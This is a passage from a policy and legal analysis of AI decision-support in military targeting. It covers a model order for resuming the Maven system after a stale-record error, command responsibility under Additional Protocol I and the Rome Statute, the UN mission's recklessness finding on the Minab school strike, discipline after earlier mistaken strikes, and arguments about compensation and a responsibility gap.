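| January 2026 AI strategy | Department policy | Pressure for speed, and a board that can waive non-statutory rules |
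| House defence bill, H.R. 8800 | Passed by the House only | Validation before continued use, in department-wide cases |
| Senate defence bill, S. 4784 | Approved in committee only | Human responsibility and a record of incidents |
| S. 4656 | Introduced and referred to committee | Written senior approval before deployment, with no restart clause |

The 2026 act also set up a working group to help the department's data systems exchange information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The group may eventually help with unconnected databases like those behind the Minab strike, but it does not affect who may restart the software that reads them.

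### A model resumption order

This order continues the invented case of the shed. An analyst saw the sofas in time, the commander cancelled the attack, and nobody was hurt. The commander then halted all nominations based on records more than five years old, while the staff went on using the rest of Maven. Because nobody died and the halt covered only one function, a theatre commander can sign the order if a tester agrees. The order expires so that continued use requires a new decision, and it records dissent so that a later reader can see which warnings the commander had received.

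| Item | Order |
|---|---|
| What resumes | Maven may again nominate fixed sites from records more than five years old, within the limits below. Only this written order lifts the halt. |
| Cause | Nobody had reviewed the shed's entry since 2015. Maven displayed it without a warning. Analysts checked all 400 old records in the queue and found 27 wrong, including the shed. |
| Repair | Database staff corrected all 27 entries at the source. Maven now blocks any nomination from an old record until an analyst attaches an image less than 30 days old. |
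| Evidence | Testers tried 300 old records that the engineers had not seen, and the block stopped every one. Its failure rate is therefore probably below 1%. In an exercise, reviewers with fresh images rejected 54 of 60 planted civilian sites, or 90%. The true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 96%. |
| Limits | A second analyst, who has not seen the first analyst's answer, must check every site in or near a town. Maven may not nominate sites that share a wall with a school or clinic. |
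| New halt | Any officer or analyst may halt this function. It stops automatically if checks find two wrong sites in any 100, or if one school or clinic passes review. |
| Expiry | Thirty days from signature, or when a new version of Maven arrives, whichever is sooner. The function then stops unless the commander signs a new order. |
| Signatories | The theatre commander accepts the remaining risk. The head of the Army's test organisation confirms that the evidence is accurate and supports these limits. The commander sends copies to the Under Secretary for policy and the armed services committees within seven days. |
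| Dissent | The civilian-harm adviser opposes resumption in towns. She expects 300 nominations from old records this month, about 20 of them wrong. Reviewers who catch 90% would let two through, and reviewers who catch 80% would let four through. She doubts that a second analyst looking at the same image would catch the rest. The commander replies that enemy supply depots in the towns are in daily use, and will review her objection after the first 50 nominations there. |

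## What commanders answer for

If a commander signs an order to resume strikes despite the civilian-harm adviser's dissent, and a strike then hits a clinic, the dissent becomes evidence of what the commander knew when signing. The strike can be a war crime, a breach of military discipline or an honest mistake, depending on what the people involved knew and what they did about it.

### Four kinds of responsibility

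| Kind | Who answers | What a case must show | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commander's own liability | Whoever ordered the attack | An unlawful attack, ordered with the state of mind that the crime requires | Prison |
| Command responsibility | A superior | Crimes by subordinates, which the superior knew or had reason to know about and failed to prevent or punish | Prison |
| Military discipline | Anyone in the force | Neglect of a duty or breach of an order, even without any wish to harm civilians | Anything from a reprimand to a court martial |
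| State responsibility | The state | A breach of international law by its forces | Compensation or a formal apology |

One strike can raise several kinds of responsibility. A commander who knowingly orders an attack on a clinic is liable for that order. A superior who learns that a subordinate gave such an order and does nothing can be liable for failing to act. An officer who skipped a required check may lose a command without having committed a war crime.

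Article 91 of Additional Protocol I and a 1907 Hague convention that the United States ratified both make a state liable to pay compensation for its forces' violations. The state can owe compensation even if no individual committed a crime. But the state must have broken a rule, as law professor Rebecca Crootof notes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). Failing to make a feasible check of the shed would break the duty to verify, whatever anyone intended. If the staff made every feasible check and still hit a civilian building, the state may not have broken a rule, and then the victims would have no claim.

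### The elements of command responsibility

Under Article 87 of the Protocol, commanders must prevent breaches of the law by people under their control, suppress those that occur and report them. They must also make sure their troops know the rules, and start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate.

Under Article 86(2), superiors can face criminal or disciplinary responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they failed to take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it. Responsibility also requires that they knew of the breach or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen.

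The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), is more detailed. Under Article 28, a military commander is criminally responsible if:

1. forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime that the Court can try;
2. the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly;
3. the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it; and
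4. the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.

The test is more lenient for civilian superiors, such as a defence minister, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

The two treaties may differ on how they treat a commander who avoids finding out what subordinates have done. In 2001, appeals judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal read a standard like the Protocol's to mean that a superior is liable only if some warning was available, and not merely for failing to look for one. That reading gives a commander who is worried about liability a reason to discourage reports. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard seems to require commanders to do more to find out, but it has proved hard to apply. In 2018 the ICC's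 appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader and the first person the Court had convicted under Article 28. The majority held that a commander need not take every conceivable measure, and that judges must consider what was practical at the time.

Maven cannot be a subordinate under either treaty, because both concern people and a war crime requires a state of mind that software does not have. If a vision model labels snow-covered buses as army lorries, and everyone from the analyst to the aircrew honestly believes the label, no subordinate has committed a crime. The commander has therefore not failed to prevent or punish one, however bad the error was.

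Command responsibility becomes relevant if someone misuses the result. Suppose an analyst recognises the bus garage but passes it as a military depot because the targeting cell is short of targets. The analyst has knowingly helped direct an attack at a civilian building. A commander who had heard that analysts were doing this and let it continue could also be liable.

Knowingly continuing to use a faulty model is the commander's own conduct. A court would examine that decision under the rules on ordering an attack, and a superior could treat it as a breach of discipline, without either having to find wrongdoing by the software.

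### One commander at three moments

Suppose nobody sees the sofas, and on Monday the commander approves the attack on the shed. A missile kills six furniture workers. The folder listed the shed as an army repair workshop, a lawyer had cleared the attack, and nobody had reported any wrong entries.

The commander did not intend to attack civilians. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the state of mind that the crime requires, and an honest belief that the shed was military would do that. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg similarly acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly thought the destruction necessary on the facts as they appeared to him.

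An honest mistake can still be careless and lead to discipline. Gary Corn, a former senior Pentagon lawyer, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. He expects the commander or the commander's advisers to know where the information came from. Here the folder showed that the entry was eleven years old. A superior could reasonably punish whoever failed to ask for a newer image, and the state may have broken its duty to verify.

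On Tuesday morning the commander reads a report that the shed was a furniture workshop and that its entry dated from 2015. That afternoon the commander approves an attack on a supposed barracks, again relying on a 2015 entry without a recent image. The building is now a hostel, and the attack kills people there.

The commander still did not know that this building was civilian, so an honest mistake remains a defence to a charge of intentionally attacking civilians. But the mistake is much harder to call reasonable, since the commander had just read about the same defect and a check would have taken 20 minutes. Recklessness means consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk. The defence could argue that the risk did not look substantial, because one bad entry is weak evidence of how many others are wrong. The prosecution would answer that nobody had a reason to take the risk, because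 the hostel would still have been there after a check. If the target had been a launcher about to fire, attacking with the same uncertainty might have been justified.

The commander's responsibility also depends on whether the report reached them. If it stayed with a duty officer, the commander did not consciously ignore it, though the duty officer may have to explain the delay.

The commander then freezes all targets that are based on old records. By the following Monday, staff have sampled 30 of the 400 and found 2 wrong, which suggests that about 25 of the remaining 370 are wrong too. The tester, the lawyer and the civilian-harm adviser all advise in writing against lifting the freeze before analysts have checked the rest, which would take about 31 hours. The commander lifts it anyway and orders attacks on 100 of the unchecked targets.

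If 25 of the 370 are wrong, about seven of the 100 will be wrong on average, and the chance that none is wrong is less than one in 1,000. The commander may sincerely believe that each building is probably military, and for any one of them that belief is about 93% likely to be right. But the commander also knew roughly how large the risk was and had a quick way to reduce it. Going ahead without doing so looks like recklessness, unless the commander had other evidence for the targets or an urgent reason to attack.

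It is less clear whether this also meets the stricter test in the Rome Statute. Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge, and knowledge includes awareness that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A prosecutor could treat the order as one decision that was almost certain to result in strikes on civilian buildings. The defence could treat it as 100 attacks, each with a 7% chance of error, and point out that the sample was small. If only one unchecked record was wrong, the chance that it was among the 100 was 27%. No court appears to have ruled on this kind of statistical knowledge in targeting.

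Ignoring advice is not a crime in itself, since advisers can be wrong and the decision is the commander's. But the written advice makes it very hard for the commander to deny having known the risk. If the commander had lifted the freeze but required fresh drone footage of each target, and the footage of one building had been misleading, honest mistake would again be a plausible defence.

### The UN mission's conclusion on Minab

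The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, published its legal conclusion about the Minab school on 17 September 2026. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that American forces had made an indiscriminate attack, which it classed as a war crime by the United States. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reproduces the finding, which is in paragraph 126 of the mission's report. EconoTimes instead names the crime of making a civilian object the object of an attack, which is not the crime in paragraph 126.

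"Reasonable grounds to believe" is also the threshold for an ICC arrest warrant, and is far below the proof required for a conviction. The mission notes that it received no American replies to its questions and had no full account of the Pentagon's inquiry.

The experts' finding depends partly on where the missile was aimed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), an Associated Press story, they concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile. They also called the school clearly identifiable.

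The second step concerns state of mind. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, quotes the mission as finding that the United States knew of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. The mission considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target worse than negligence. In *UN Report*, an article for the advocacy site Antiwar.com, Anzalone (2026) quotes a further passage in which the mission equates acting "wilfully" with recklessness.

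Reuters also reports that the mission said American forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who described the outdated record to reporters did not offer this explanation. Both accounts could be true, because a new tip about a person can be added to an outdated record of a building. If there was such a tip, it might explain the urgency, but it would not show that the building was still military.

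Human rights groups had earlier raised the question of what the attackers knew or should have known. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US/Israel* (2026) called for an investigation into whether those responsible should have known that a school was there. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* said that if the attackers had not identified the school, that would indicate gross negligence and a serious violation of the law. If they knew about the school and did not take precautions such as striking at night, the attack would be reckless and a possible war crime. The mission went further than Amnesty by finding recklessness without finding that anyone knew the building was a school.

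Lawyers can object to both of the mission's steps. Article 51(4) of the Protocol defines indiscriminate attacks to include those "not directed at a specific military objective". The missiles at Minab were aimed at a specific building that staff reportedly believed was military, which sounds more like a mistaken attack than an indiscriminate one. Woodcock and Dorsey had answered this objection in July, writing that relying on information known to be outdated is arguably reckless disregard for civilians rather than a genuine accident.

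Whether recklessness is enough depends on which law a court applies. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness could satisfy the requirement of wilfulness for attacks on civilians. The Rome Statute's general rule of intent and knowledge is stricter, and the Statute does not list indiscriminate attacks as a separate crime. In the Opinio Juris article *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) has no doubt that American forces committed war crimes during the conflict, but thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

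A harder problem for a prosecutor is that the mission attributes recklessness to the United States as a whole. According to the former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst whom Woodcock and Dorsey cite, staff routinely warned senior personnel that target records had gone years without review. He also alleged that the agency had fully developed only a small fraction of the potential targets in Iran. If he is right, some intelligence managers knew about the risk, but that does not show that the officer who approved the Minab strike did. A criminal court would normally have to find that a particular person both knew about the risk and took part in the attack, while the state can be responsible for failing to connect what its own staff knew.

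The American government rejected the report. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* quotes White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly as saying that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. She accused the Human Rights Council, which created the mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades". The State Department said that it gave the findings no credibility and that the United States had withdrawn from the Council. In June, before the report, President Trump had said that nobody attacked the school on purpose. None of these statements addresses the charge of recklessness, which does not require anyone to have attacked the school on purpose.

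The answer might be in the Pentagon's own findings. On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to say by 26 October when he would release them. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the 3 November midterm elections. The findings were still unpublished later in November.

A trial at the ICC is unlikely. Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the Rome Statute, so the Court could take the case only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred it. The Trump administration has also imposed sanctions on the Court's officials (O'Brien, 2026, *Six months into the US‑Iran war, will there be any accountability*).

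### Discipline after three earlier strikes

When armed forces have punished anyone for a misidentification, they have usually done so through military discipline, which does not require an international court. Information about these outcomes comes mainly from the two militaries' own announcements. No public account attributes any of the three strikes to AI decision-support.

| Strike | What the military found | Discipline |
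|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, Afghanistan, October 2015: an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières | The crew mistook the hospital for a nearby building held by the Taliban. Some personnel broke the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but unintentionally | American commanders disciplined 16 people, including a general, for their parts in the attack. Measures included removal from command, reprimands, counselling and retraining |
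| Kabul, August 2021: an American drone killed ten civilians, seven of them children | Errors in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of law | None. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted the recommendations of two senior commanders |
| Gaza, April 2024: Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in three cars | Staff mistook the workers for militants, and the attack broke standing procedures | Israel's chief of staff dismissed a brigade's fire-support commander and its chief of staff, and reprimanded three more senior commanders |

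The Pentagon brought no criminal charges over Kunduz because, according to The News' *The recklessness of war crimes*, it reasoned that the violations had not been intentional. That reasoning would rule out charges for a reckless attack as well as a careless one. Israel does not appear to have announced any charges over the World Central Kitchen strike either.

At Kunduz, information reached the people who needed it too late. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, told reporters that Médecins Sans Frontières had phoned an American headquarters 12 minutes after the attack began. The headquarters and the special-operations commander took another 17 minutes to understand the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped firing. In Gaza, the aid workers had coordinated their route with the Israeli military, but the drone operators did not have that information.

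In these three cases, discipline was tied more closely to broken rules than to the number of deaths. The militaries found clear breaches at Kunduz and in Gaza, and punished people. After Kabul, the Pentagon's spokesman blamed a breakdown in process and denied that there had been negligence or misconduct. That explanation is uncomfortable because people design and supervise processes, but it shows why discipline can become less likely when more people contribute to an error.

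The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a closer precedent for a strike based on a stale record, because the databases had the embassy in the wrong place. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers for their part in preparing the target. So people who supply bad target information can be disciplined, as well as those who approve or fire a weapon. After Minab, that could include managers at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who do not work for Central Command.

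A written halt or resumption order makes discipline easier in later cases. If the order requires an image less than 30 days old and an officer approves a target without one, an investigator can identify the breach in minutes. Without the order, the investigator has to show that the officer's judgment was unreasonable under wartime conditions, and a sympathetic superior may well disagree.

### Whether there is a responsibility gap

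The dispute over a "responsibility gap" developed around autonomous weapons. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if a machine chose its own targets, it might be unfair to blame its programmers or the commander for what it did, and pointless to blame the machine. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, replied in 2013 that a person still decides to use the weapon and is responsible for that decision.

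Schmitt's reply is stronger when software only recommends targets, because a person also approves each one. The Pentagon takes a similar position, and Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions".

Woodcock and Dorsey think AI makes responsibility harder to assign, though they do not claim that it disappears. As more people and programs handle a target, it becomes harder to trace what each person knew or ignored. Good logs would solve much of this problem. Woodcock and Dorsey also fear the fast pace of decisions, and logs would not help with that, because an officer whose command allowed 72 seconds for each target can show that the decision met the command's own standard. Investigators would then have to judge whoever set the standard.

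Another argument for a gap concerns intent. A 2021 opinion article in The News warns that the ICC could acquit someone who bombards a town without considering the high risk to civilians, because that person lacked intent. It argues that recklessness should be enough for war crimes. Judges could probably convict in more cases than the article suggests, since a person can be certain enough of killing civilians to meet the knowledge requirement. But the article is right that taking a serious risk does not always meet that requirement.

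If lowering the threshold made awareness of some risk enough for a conviction, almost any large campaign would be a crime, including one with excellent checks. A commander who attacks 13,000 targets with a 1% error rate, for example, should expect about 130 mistakes. A workable offence would have to be limited to unjustified risks, such as those that a quick and available check would have removed.

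Those who think existing law is sufficient can also point to national military law. American service members can be court-martialed for dereliction of duty through simple neglect, and for negligent homicide. In April 2002, Major Harry Schmidt, an American pilot, bombed Canadian troops who were training in Afghanistan, killing four, shortly after a controller had told him to hold fire. The Air Force charged him with involuntary manslaughter but later dropped that charge. In 2004 a general found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700.

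Schmidt's case shows that prosecutors can bring charges over a mistake in combat, at least when the victims are allied soldiers and the accused ignored an instruction. No one faced charges after Kunduz, where ten times as many people died. The cases differed, partly because the Kunduz crew had not heard an order to hold fire. Still, part of the reason for the different outcomes seems to be that the military rarely uses the law it already has.

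Crootof accepts the high bar for war crimes and thinks nobody should be criminally liable if nobody acted wilfully. But she objects that neither international nor domestic law gives victims of accidents a remedy. International courts may convict someone without compensating the people harmed, and contractors are largely protected from product liability. She therefore wants ways to compensate civilians and hold institutions accountable for accidents, along with a redesign of how the Pentagon selects targets. Misidentification is too common for a system based only on individual wrongdoing to handle well. Research she cites, covering more than 2,000 incidents, attributed half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan to it.

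The United States has paid compensation for mistaken attacks without a conviction. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of people killed when one of its warships shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, but it did not accept legal liability. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, it paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the victims.

Even small compensation payments could change what a command does, although a rich military could treat them as a fee and carry on. Suppose an analyst's time costs $100 an hour and 1% of 13,000 targets are wrong. Checking every target for 20 minutes would cost about $433,000, or about $3,300 per error if the checks caught all 130. After Kunduz, the United States paid families $6,000 for each person killed, which is more than the estimated cost of catching one error. This rough calculation leaves out delay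 and new imagery, and the incentive works only if the money comes from the budget of the command that made the mistake.

Another objection is that institutional responsibility lets individuals escape blame, which could happen if a payment closed the case. A military can avoid this by paying compensation as soon as it confirms the harm, while investigators continue to examine what each person knew. Separating payment from the investigation would also give staff less reason to hide an error like the one at the shed, because they could admit that the building was a furniture workshop without blaming a particular colleague.
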